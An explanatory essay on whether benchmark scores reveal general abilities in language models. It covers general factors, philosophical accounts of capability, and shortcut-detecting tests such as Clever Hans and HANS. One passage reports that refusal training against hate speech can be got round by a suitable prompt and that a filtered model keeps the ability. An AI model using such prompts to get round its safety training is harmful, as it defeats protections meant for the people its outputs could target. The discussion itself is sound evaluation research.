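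*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking beyond correlations. If there is one factor, a person's score on one test determines her scores on all the others, apart from each test's remainder. Thomson's model allows any combination of scores. But to use this difference to tell the two models apart, one would have to separate the remainders from the rest of the scores, and a remainder may include lasting skills as well as luck.

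### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a different explanation, called mutualism. They compare the mind to a lake. Suppose that lakes with clear water also tend to have more fish and more kinds of plants. A general "lake quality" needn't be the cause, because the clear water, fish and plants may each help the others.

In their model, a child starts with several undeveloped processes, such as memory and reasoning. Each process grows towards a limit of its own, and its growth also gets a boost from the others. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child to develop better strategies, which in turn make her memory more efficient. Growth stops when:

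level of a process = its own limit + boosts from the other processes

If a child has two processes, each with a limit of 3 and each receiving a boost equal to half the other's level, both end up at 6, which is the limit of 3 plus a boost of 3. If another child has a limit of 6 for the first process and 3 for the second, her levels end up at 10 and 8. Her second process is also stronger than the first child's, although its limit is the same. If the two limits vary by the same amount across children and are uncorrelated, the final levels correlate at 0.8.

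A statistician would find a strong general factor in those levels. Unlike Thomson's correlations, the correlations behind this factor would remain even if each test measured a single process, because the processes themselves have become correlated.

### Differences between people and processes within them

All of these models describe differences between people. In 2003, the psychologists Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that such a factor need not describe a process within any one person.

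Suppose a class takes several arithmetic tests and a single factor fits the scores perfectly. The pupils at the top may remember most of the answers, those in the middle may add in columns, and those at the bottom may count. The factor ranks the pupils by success, but it doesn't show that they all use the same ability and that some have more of it.

A factor analysis can also miss an ability that everyone needs. All the pupils have to read the digits, but if they all read them equally well, reading can't explain any difference in their scores, and no factor will correspond to it. Factors depend on who takes the tests, so if a few pupils with poor eyesight join the class, a new factor may appear.

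### General factors in language models

Researchers compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. With scores from enough models, they can apply the methods used to analyze people's test scores, with each model in place of a person and each benchmark in place of a test.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed test scores from 591 language models and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% for people. They had planned to group the tests by human abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't get a statistical model with those groups to fit. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests covered too narrow a range.

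Later studies found the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the correlations between eight benchmarks were all positive and averaged 0.82. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in a core set of five benchmarks.

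*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also examined the correlations that remained after removing that factor. Scores on difficult mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school word problems correlated with scores on writing programs, while the two pairs were negatively correlated with each other. This might indicate separate abilities for reasoning and for carrying out a procedure, but the analysis covered only 19 models. Removing the factor also forces some of the remaining correlations to be negative, so the negative correlation between the pairs is weaker evidence than it looks.

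### Does the factor just measure size?

Larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so benchmark scores will correlate if the models in a study differ greatly in size. This could produce a general factor without any general ability. Spearman had a similar problem with age, since older boys are usually ahead in most subjects, so for one of his measures he subtracted each boy's rank in age from his rank in school.

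Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to correct for model size using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he subtracted the score expected from each model's size, so size explained some of the pattern but far from all of it.

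When Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. He believes that both this factor and Ilić and Gignac's general factor are proxies for size.

His alternative, the "structured capabilities" model, has two stages. A model's size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence its scores. Each task also has its own error, which covers things like confusing instructions. Scores follow an S-shaped curve, because a very weak model still gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, and a very strong one can't score above full marks.

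With this method, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning with a feel for meaning, and to keeping track of many steps. The factor linked to keeping track of steps emerged mainly in the largest models.

But including size doesn't seem to have split the factor. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and found almost the same three main factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size still accounts for between 38% and 55% of the differences on each of the three factors in his preferred model. His results therefore show that a dominant factor can depend on the shape of the curve the statistician assumes, but not that the factor only reflects size.

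Kearns then left out each of the 19 tasks in turn and tested how well abilities estimated from the other 18 predict scores on it. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to learn how they relate to the abilities, then predicted the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that summarises benchmark scores without allowing for errors on particular tasks, and 3.56 for size alone.

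His method beat the earlier one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of the average advantage came from a single task. Both methods beat size alone by a much larger margin. A model's scores on some tasks seem to help predict its scores on others, even when its size is already known.

### Rating the questions

A factor depends on which models are in the sample. If next year's models all do equally well on arithmetic, arithmetic will no longer explain any difference between them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids this by starting with the questions.

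One method uses 18 rubrics to rate how much a question demands of different kinds of ability and knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these rubrics to choose smaller sets of test questions, and describes ratings from 0 to 5 that another language model, GPT-4o, assigned. A word problem about train times might get a 3 for quantitative reasoning and a 1 for knowledge of everyday life. Researchers can then build a profile of a system's abilities by comparing the demands of the questions it answers correctly with the demands of those it gets wrong.

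A second program uses a new question's demands, and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess, to predict whether the system will answer it correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* claims high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks that the program has not seen. Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks is harder than predicting them on more questions of a familiar kind, and more useful to someone deciding where to use a system.

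But a rating describes a question, not how a system answers it. GPT-4o might rate 36 + 59 as a question about quantitative reasoning, though one of the three pupils answered it from memory. The ratings could still predict success, because people may rarely write down sums that are hard to calculate, which would make a system less likely to remember them.

### A human checklist for general intelligence

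*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Its checklist has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the account of human abilities that Ilić and Gignac had tried to apply. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks on two abilities and no marks on another.

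*A Definition of AGI* justifies the equal weights as a way to reward breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that fixing the list beforehand helps because a system can't pass by excelling only at what it happens to be good at. It adds that doing well in many areas is different from coping with new conditions, and that the definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough.

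The checklist makes most sense as a standard for calling a system generally intelligent. One can reasonably require an AI to do well in all ten areas without assuming that it has ten corresponding parts. The theory behind the list describes how people differ from one another, which doesn't establish that each ability is a separate component, even in people. There is less reason to expect the same divisions in language models, so Kearns warns against applying whole classifications of human abilities to them.

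### When is a factor a component?

A factor can predict outcomes well without being a component of the system that produced the scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that people's general factor predicts their school results, income and lifespan. It also distinguishes treating the factor as a cause of test performance from treating it as a consequence. Thomson, whom Tredoux quotes, thought that factors might be no more real than an index of the cost of living. Such an index can help to predict wage claims even though it is only a summary of prices.

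More predictions of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. If a fifth test in Thomson's model used 49% of the elements, it would correlate at 0.42, 0.56, 0.35 and 0.63 with the other four. A single-factor model predicts the same correlations for a test with a loading of 0.7.

Changing the system is more informative, but not every change helps. If an illness knocked out a random tenth of the elements, scores would fall most on the tests with the highest loadings, relative to the usual spread of scores on each test. Weakening a single general ability would lower scores in the same proportions, so the drop wouldn't show which had happened. Making a language model smaller may well leave the same ambiguity.

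A more selective change could tell the two apart. In the example with 10,000 elements, about 1,728 are used in tests 1 and 2 but not test 3. Disabling only those would lower scores on tests 1 and 2 but not test 3. Damage to a general component would lower all three scores, and damage to a skill used in only one test would lower only that test's score. Mutualism predicts that if a child gets better at one process while she is still developing, the others will improve later.

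To treat a factor as a component, researchers would need to find something inside a system that they can weaken separately. Weakening it should lower scores most on the tests that load most heavily on the factor, and the same amount of damage elsewhere should not produce this pattern. They would also need to show this within individual systems, since a pattern across thousands of models may not hold inside any one of them. Kearns says that his model can't establish causes and suggests experiments on the internal workings of language models. Kim and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, but they looked for ten human abilities rather than a general factor.

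## Which successes count as having the ability?

A pupil who copied 57 from her neighbour hasn't shown that she can add 23 and 34, even though a factor analysis counts every correct answer in a system's favour. Philosophers disagree about which successes count towards an ability, mainly about whether reliable success is enough or whether it also matters how the system succeeds.

### Reliable success

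In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who build and test AI models mostly work with the idea that a model can do something if it does it reliably under at least some conditions. Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes. A program that picks every word at random from a list of 50,000 will print 57 after "What is 23 + 34?" about once in 50,000 attempts, but nobody would say that it can add.

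A language model's answers also depend on conditions such as how the tester words the question, whether she gives worked examples first, and how the software turns the model's probabilities into words. Harding and Sharadin compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where an expert is examining vases. An expert who can't recognise a forgery in poor light hasn't lost his ability to recognise forgeries, so it is enough if he succeeds under one suitable set of conditions.

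This is too generous. One of Harding and Sharadin's examples is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that prints 57 gives the right answer, but it only has to copy a number. A tester could write a similar prompt for each of the 8,100 two-digit sums, with the right answer in the instruction. A program that can only copy would then get every sum right.

A system also has to succeed over some range of cases, and a tester may choose too narrow a range. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who correctly sorts a set of vases into Ming originals and forgeries. He might have seen those vases before, with their labels, and remembered which was which. Or he might be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones, if the forgeries in the set happen to be worn. In either case, he could easily go wrong on a new set that included some well-preserved forgeries. AI models can also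 pass tests from memory. Harding and Sharadin report that Kıcıman and colleagues, studying causal reasoning in GPT-4, found that the model had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

### Would it succeed if it tried?

A model that copies 57 isn't trying to add. Since G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, many philosophers have linked ability to trying. According to the conditional analysis, a person can do something if, and only if, she would do it if she tried. Some versions replace "tried" with "chose" or "intended". This explains why a swimmer who is reading on the sofa still has the ability to swim, since she would swim if she tried.

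There are counterexamples in both directions. In 1956, J. L. Austin described a golfer who misses a short putt and is annoyed because he could have holed it. He may be right, even though he tried and failed. In 1968, Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets that remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hands, so he would take one if he chose to. But his horror of them stops him from choosing to, so it seems that he can't. Harding and Sharadin mention a third kind of case, in which someone can dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes her so nervous that she flails about.

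The golfer is the easiest case, since we can require that a person would usually succeed, not that she always would. For the other two, Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017 that someone can do a thing if trying to perform some action available to her would typically result in her doing it. The dancer might dance if she tried to follow the music, but the man with the sweets can't bring himself to try anything that would end with a sweet in his hand.

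### What counts as trying for a language model?

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to language models by asking what best explains a model's output rather than whether the model tried, so they don't have to assume that it has intentions. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when being directed at X best explains its output.

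They also propose a behavioural test for whether an output is directed at X. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to X, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" shouldn't. A model following an instruction to output 57 fails this test, because it still prints 57 when the question becomes 24 + 34. A model following an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, because it will probably print a different number when the tester writes "plus" instead of "+".

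The output doesn't have to be correct. A model that answers 58, and then 59 when 23 becomes 24, may well be trying to add and making a mistake. But taken literally, the test is rather weak. A model that multiplies instead of adding also changes its answer when the numbers change but not when only the wording does, so its answer of 4 to 2 + 2 would pass as an attempt to add. Harding and Sharadin say that the tester must therefore look for changes that separate the rival explanations. Here she could ask for 2 + 3, because a model that adds will answer 5 and one that multiplies will answer 6.

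To find out whether a model can do X, Harding and Sharadin would give it many questions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts at X, and see how often it succeeds on the rest. This method handles refusals well. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model far less likely to write hate speech, for example. But this training changes the model relatively little, and a suitable prompt can get round it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model can still write hate speech but tries to less often. Similarly, they say that a model behind a filter that blocks every harmful output keeps the general ability to write hate speech, even though the model and filter together can't produce it.

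Discarding outputs in which the model didn't try can leave very little evidence. A model that tries in only two of a hundred outputs and succeeds both times has a perfect record, so Harding and Sharadin advise caution about models that rarely try. They are less sure what to say about a model that never tries. If training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, they would want to say that the training had removed the ability, even though it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

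This is the problem of the man with the sweets again, and they say they could use the same repair. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it, so a model with no real chance of producing hate speech would lack the ability. That fits awkwardly with their other suggestion that if a small amount of further training is enough to make a model do something, this is indirect evidence that it could do it already. A model that never tries to write hate speech might start again after very little training. The first suggestion would then imply that the model had lacked the ability, while the second would count the retraining as evidence that it had the ability all along.

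Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant, so the tester may have no irrelevant change to try. A behavioural test also cannot separate two abilities that lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. They think this may apply to understanding a text and merely being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. Telling these apart might require looking inside the model.

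Harding and Sharadin concede that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, it would seem fair to say he can detect forgeries. If he remembered only the test vases, he might fail on others, but in this case there are no others. By the same reasoning, a pupil who has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums can add two-digit numbers. Her answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when only the wording changes, so she passes the test as well as a pupil who works the sums out.

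### A machine that looks up its replies

Other philosophers would hesitate to accept success from memory. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

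When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and types the fourth line of one of them. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, but he says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun. Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour, actual or possible, is enough for intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces the behaviour.

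Block doesn't require machines to think as people do. He imagines that Martians trade with us and write for our journals, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians were intelligent. But his view does exclude some procedures. He says the lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say much more about what richness is.

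To answer the objection that he is simply giving "intelligent" a new meaning, Block describes a man named Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop thinking of Jones as a genius, which suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence already takes account of how people get their results. But the example supports less than Block needs, because a tester could expose Jones by having him play a single grandmaster, while no question within the hour would expose the lookup machine.

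Block says his machine has the capacity to give sensible replies in a conversation, which is why he can use it against people who define intelligence as that capacity. His argument is compatible with what Harding and Sharadin say about Kevin, because they ask only whether Kevin can detect forgeries, not whether he is intelligent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Its conversation would certainly have some oddities. For example, it couldn't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished their list. Block replies to this point that someone who knows nothing of current events can still be intelligent.

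### How large would the list be?

Nobody could build this machine, because there are too many possible strings to store. A language model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and might have 50,000 to choose from. A passage of 100 tokens, about a paragraph, could then be any of 50,000^100 strings, or roughly 10^470, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but excluding those still leaves too many. Block considers only meaningful sentences of 20 words, supposes that there are 10^15 of them, and gets 10^1500 possible conversations of 100 sentences.

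He replies that he doesn't need a machine that anyone could build. If "intelligence" simply meant the capacity to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. To refute the definition, it is enough that such a machine is conceivable. (He also speculates that, if matter were infinitely divisible, the whole list might fit into a space the size of a human head.)

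The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper at a 1978 conference. According to Block, Dennett defined intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids this kind of explosion, in which every extra sentence multiplies the size of the task. Block answers that Dennett has conceded the main point, because the new condition is about what happens inside the system. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not be intelligent, since our own methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, some version of the lookup machine may be intelligent.

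Block seems right about the definition, but Dennett's point still helps to support using behaviour as *evidence*. If a machine of ordinary size can reply sensibly to whatever people type for an hour, we can conclude that it isn't looking up whole conversations, just as we can conclude that a machine that sorts 1,000 cards in a morning isn't trying every order. How much we can conclude depends on the task. There are only 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, so a pupil who gets them all right may have memorised them. There are about 8 × 10^19 sums of two ten-digit numbers, and nobody could memorise more than a tiny fraction of them.

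This rules out only pure lookup. Block points out that a machine could combine a much smaller list with tricks like those in a program Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it might respond with a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Block thinks such a hybrid might do as well as most people in a long test, because people get bored and stop paying attention.

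### Success by an unfamiliar procedure

Block chose a procedure that almost anyone would consider too crude for intelligence. The procedures inside real AI systems are harder to judge, and people may dismiss one merely because they don't use it themselves. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mistake "mechanistic chauvinism". Someone makes it if they conclude that a language model that performs as well as people isn't really competent, only because its method is different.

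Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for success on a task under fair testing conditions. Conditions aren't fair if the system can succeed by luck, for example because the correct answers happen to be words it produces often, or if something unrelated to the ability gets in its way. The system's procedure must also be robust and generalise. A model that learned a general way of adding would be competent at addition even if people add differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) said that a model relying instead on a giant table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent, because it couldn't apply what it had memorised to new cases.

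By this standard, the pupil who adds 36 and 59 by counting on is competent, since counting works for any two whole numbers if she has enough time. The two parallel paths that Anthropic found in Claude may also qualify, if they work for a wide range of sums. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models is harder to classify, because those rough rules have gaps, and Millière and Rathkopf don't say how many gaps a procedure can have and still be robust.

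Their reason for rejecting the table also doesn't apply to every table. The pupil who memorised a table of all 8,100 two-digit sums has no new two-digit sums to fail on. She might fail on 123 + 456, but that would show only that she can't add three-digit numbers.

Millière and Rathkopf see mechanistic chauvinism in the debate about whether language models know grammar. Models' judgements about which sentences are acceptable often match people's, but many linguists in Chomsky's tradition deny that the models have real grammatical competence, on the grounds that they are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Millière and Rathkopf reply that studies of the models' internals suggest that they do represent the structure of sentences, though perhaps not in the way linguistic theory describes. If competence required the human mechanism by definition, no such study could count in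 a model's favour. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, but think those abilities should guide what researchers look for rather than serve as a list of requirements.

They call the other bias "auxiliary oversight". It means taking a failure as proof that a system lacks an ability, and overlooking other possible causes. One such cause is an extra task hidden in the test. Hu and Frank studied whether language models are sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They asked the models which sentence was better English, and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models often did better on the comparison, presumably because it didn't require them to answer a question about grammar.

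A comparison with people can be unfair in a similar way. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did at least as well as the people.

A model may also fail because it doesn't get enough computation. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that can repeat an internal step as many times as the tester chooses. They gave it a sentence about someone who wanted to put glow sticks in jars but had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. After a few steps, it favoured "jars". After more steps, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

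Finally, one process inside a system can interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that networks learning modular addition can have a general procedure while memorised answers still spoil their results on new sums. Millière and Rathkopf conclude that such a network is already competent, although its score doesn't show it. One could object that a procedure so easily overridden by other processes is a fragile sort of competence. They answer that researchers can isolate the general procedure and see that it works by itself. This is a good reason to say the network contains a working procedure for addition, but that may not matter to someone who needs correct sums from the whole network.

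### Where the answers agree and differ

The table below applies the four views to the claim that a person or program can add two-digit numbers. Block wrote about intelligence, so his column shows what would follow from treating "add" the way he treats "intelligent".

| Case | Reliable success under some conditions | Harding and Sharadin | Block | Millière and Rathkopf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program prints random words and once prints the right sum | No | No | No | No |
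| A pupil has memorised only the 20 sums on a leaked test | No | No | No | No |
| A program can only copy, and every prompt contains the answer | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pupil has memorised all 8,100 sums | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| A pupil adds by counting on | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

All four views exclude luck and leaked answers, although someone who relies on success alone has to check performance on other questions as well as the leaked ones. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. One good explanation is that the tutor has been reusing questions and the student has memorised the answers.

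They warn that a failure counts against an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. For instance, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but that may be because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say "two", although they know the story is about Noah.

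If two people disagree about whether a student has memorised the test, they disagree about a fact. They expect different results on the next set of questions, and one of them will be wrong. The same is true if they disagree about whether a language model's unfamiliar way of adding will work for longer numbers or is really a stored list of answers.

A dispute about the pupil who has memorised all 8,100 sums is only about words, like the one about whether the pupil who recalled 95 had "added". People could avoid this dispute by saying that the first pupil can give the sums but doesn't work them out.

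Block wouldn't say the same of disagreements about intelligence. He appeals to Hilary Putnam's view that some words refer to natural kinds. Something can look like gold and turn out not to be gold, and a chemist who says so isn't changing the meaning of the word. If "intelligent" works the same way, we could discover that a machine isn't intelligent even though it converses sensibly.

This may be right, but only if the word refers to a natural kind, and Block himself doubts that all intelligent behaviour involves a single kind of processing. He also allows that if people turned out to work like his lookup machine, he might have to call the machine intelligent. "Add two-digit numbers" seems even less likely to refer to a natural kind, since it has two meanings.

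The choice of words can still have practical consequences. Kevin's memory is enough for an auction house that handles only vases he has seen, but not for a museum about to buy a newly discovered one. A teacher who hears that her new pupil can add may start him on three-digit sums, so she would want to know if he had only memorised the two-digit ones. How the system succeeds may matter much less for harmful abilities, since the people a model insults have little reason to care whether it composed the words or remembered them. Harding and Sharadin note that we might be concerned about a model if there is any situation in which it produces hate speech.

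## What can further behavioural tests show about the procedure?

To find out which of two procedures someone is using, a tester looks for an input on which the procedures would lead to different answers, different times or different mistakes. A museum that wants to know how Kevin recognises forgeries could show him a vase dug up last week. If he has only memorised vases, he will have no basis for judging it, but if he judges by the glaze, he should do about as well as usual. Harding and Sharadin use the same method when they ask for 2 + 3 as well as 2 + 2, and timing the card sorters on a longer list is another example.

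A teacher could use a few more sums to tell apart the three pupils who wrote 95. The pupil who remembered the answer to 36 + 59 may be stuck on 37 + 58. The pupil who counts on will take much longer on 59 + 36 than on 59 + 3, because she has to count 36 steps instead of three. The pupil who adds in columns should take about the same time on both. Their mistakes should differ too. Someone who loses her place while counting will probably write 94 or 96, whereas someone who forgets to carry will write 85.

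### A horse that could add

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed to read, spell, do sums and recognise musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping his right forefoot. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans in 1904. Pfungst's account appeared in English as *Clever Hans (the horse of Mr. Von Osten)* (1911).

Hans might have worked out the answers or picked up a signal from the person asking. Either way, he would answer correctly when the questioner knew the answer, so Pfungst compared those cases with ones in which nobody present knew it. When he showed Hans number cards, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner had seen the card, but in only 8% of 49 tests if nobody had. For sums, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 out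 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men repeated the same sums knowing the totals.

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of test, so tiredness or a bad mood couldn't explain the difference. He also had to make sure that nobody else gave the answer away. When he asked Hans what day of the week certain dates fell on, Hans got 4 out of 14 right, but the horse's keeper was there and knew those four answers. Hans failed on dates further off, which the keeper couldn't easily work out.

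Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders to find out whether the signal was visual. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he couldn't. In another 11 tests, nobody could tell whether he had managed to look round. Unclear tests mattered more with the smaller blinders that von Osten had supplied first. With those, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he couldn't see the questioner and 72% of the 39 unclear ones. Von Osten counted the unclear tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. That raised Hans's score for those tests to about 53%, so he seemed not to need a visual signal.

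The signal turned out to be a tiny movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly without realising it, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped.

Some people thought the questioner might be reacting to the horse instead. To check, one observer timed the questioner's head movement and another timed when Hans began to draw back his foot. With Pfungst and another man, Schillings, as questioners, the head moved first in 74% to 100% of the measurements in each series. But von Osten's movements were much harder to see. In all of one observer's first eight measurements of him, Hans seemed to stop before von Osten moved. In the same observer's next 27, the head moved first in 48% and Hans stopped first in 22%, with the rest too close to separate. Pfungst attributed the improvement to practice, which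 is plausible, since an observer who notices a movement late will also stop his watch late.

Pfungst had better evidence than the stopwatch timings. He could make Hans tap any number by deliberately moving his own head, and could make him answer wrongly by keeping still.

Pfungst concluded that Hans couldn't count at all, partly because the horse's mistakes were so large. When the questioner turned his back on a frame of seven coloured balls, Hans tapped 9 and later 14, which is too far out for a simple miscount. Pfungst seems right that Hans wasn't counting to get his answers. It is less clear that Hans was incapable of counting, since von Osten had rewarded him for answers he could get by watching people's heads, and he had little reason to do anything harder.

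### Sentences that share their words

Pfungst could remove the cue by having the questioner turn his back or by covering the horse's eyes. A tester can't remove a cue that is part of the question, but she can write new questions in which it points to the wrong answer.

Researchers have often tested language models by asking whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right because it can handle the passive, or because it answers yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the first sentence to "The actor was paid by the judge". The correct answer is then no, but a model that only checks for shared words will still answer yes.

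McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, had reason to suspect this shortcut. In MNLI, a standard set of training examples, it gave the right answer in 2,158 of the cases to which it applied and the wrong one in 261, so a model that relied on it would be right 89% of the time in those cases. They wrote a new test, HANS, with 30,000 pairs of sentences, which covers the word-matching shortcut and two narrower ones. In one of these, the answer is yes if the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. In the other, the answer is yes if the second sentence is a complete clause or phrase within the first. The shortcuts give the right answer in only half of the pairs.

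They also tried to rule out other explanations for failure. They left out pairs such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could answer using only the fact that books don't read. For sentences that depend on how a particular verb works, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data.

All four models did well on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcuts were right. When the shortcuts were wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given them 50%. These low scores are more informative than scores near 50% would have been, because a model must be doing something systematic to be wrong nearly every time.

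But BERT, the strongest of the four models, didn't follow the word-matching rule exactly. It correctly answered no for 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", which the rule would always get wrong. It got none right when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first. Earlier tests had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects when choosing the form of a verb, so it probably had this information but didn't use it here. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set reduced the problem.

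### One model trained a hundred times

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether copies of a model with the same design, the same training examples and almost the same score use the same procedure. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, meaning they trained the existing model further for a particular task. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of the small component that turned BERT's output into an answer.

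On the standard questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. On the HANS questions that swap subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%, a difference that the standard scores barely indicated.

All 100 copies also gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 standard questions. These shared mistakes don't necessarily mean that the copies worked in the same way, because some of the questions arguably have the wrong answer in the key, and others require knowledge that few of the copies could have had, such as the length of a forearm. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a shared procedure if the procedure would produce those particular mistakes and a fault in the questions wouldn't.

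Later researchers also found differences inside the copies. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used sentence structure and another that used something like a bag of words, which ignores word order. It also reports a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lay in separate regions of the space of possible settings. If a network's settings are pictured as a place in a landscape, and its error as the height of the ground there, each group was in its own valley, with higher ground between them.

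Models newer than BERT usually answer these questions from a prompt, without fine-tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion connections. The models did rather poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no worked examples, and much better when it contained even one.

Small models can still have trouble with HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion connections. This figure alone doesn't show whether the model uses the shortcuts. A model that always used them would get 50%, by being right on one half of the test and wrong on the other, and a model that guessed would also get about 50%. Telling them apart requires separate scores for the two halves.

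### Questions without the picture

A tester can also remove something that the intended procedure needs. In some medical benchmarks, a model has to diagnose a patient from a short description and an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. If the model is using the image, it should do much worse when the image is removed.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues removed the images from medical benchmark questions and found that leading models, including GPT-5, often still chose the right answer. The models may have worked it out from the patient's age and symptoms or the wording of the options, or they may have seen the question in training. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model can read medical images.

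This doesn't show that the models ignore the image when they have it. A good doctor could also do better than chance from the description alone, but would still look at the scan if she had it. A more informative test would keep the text the same and swap in an image that makes another of the options correct. A model that relies on the text will give the same answer as before.

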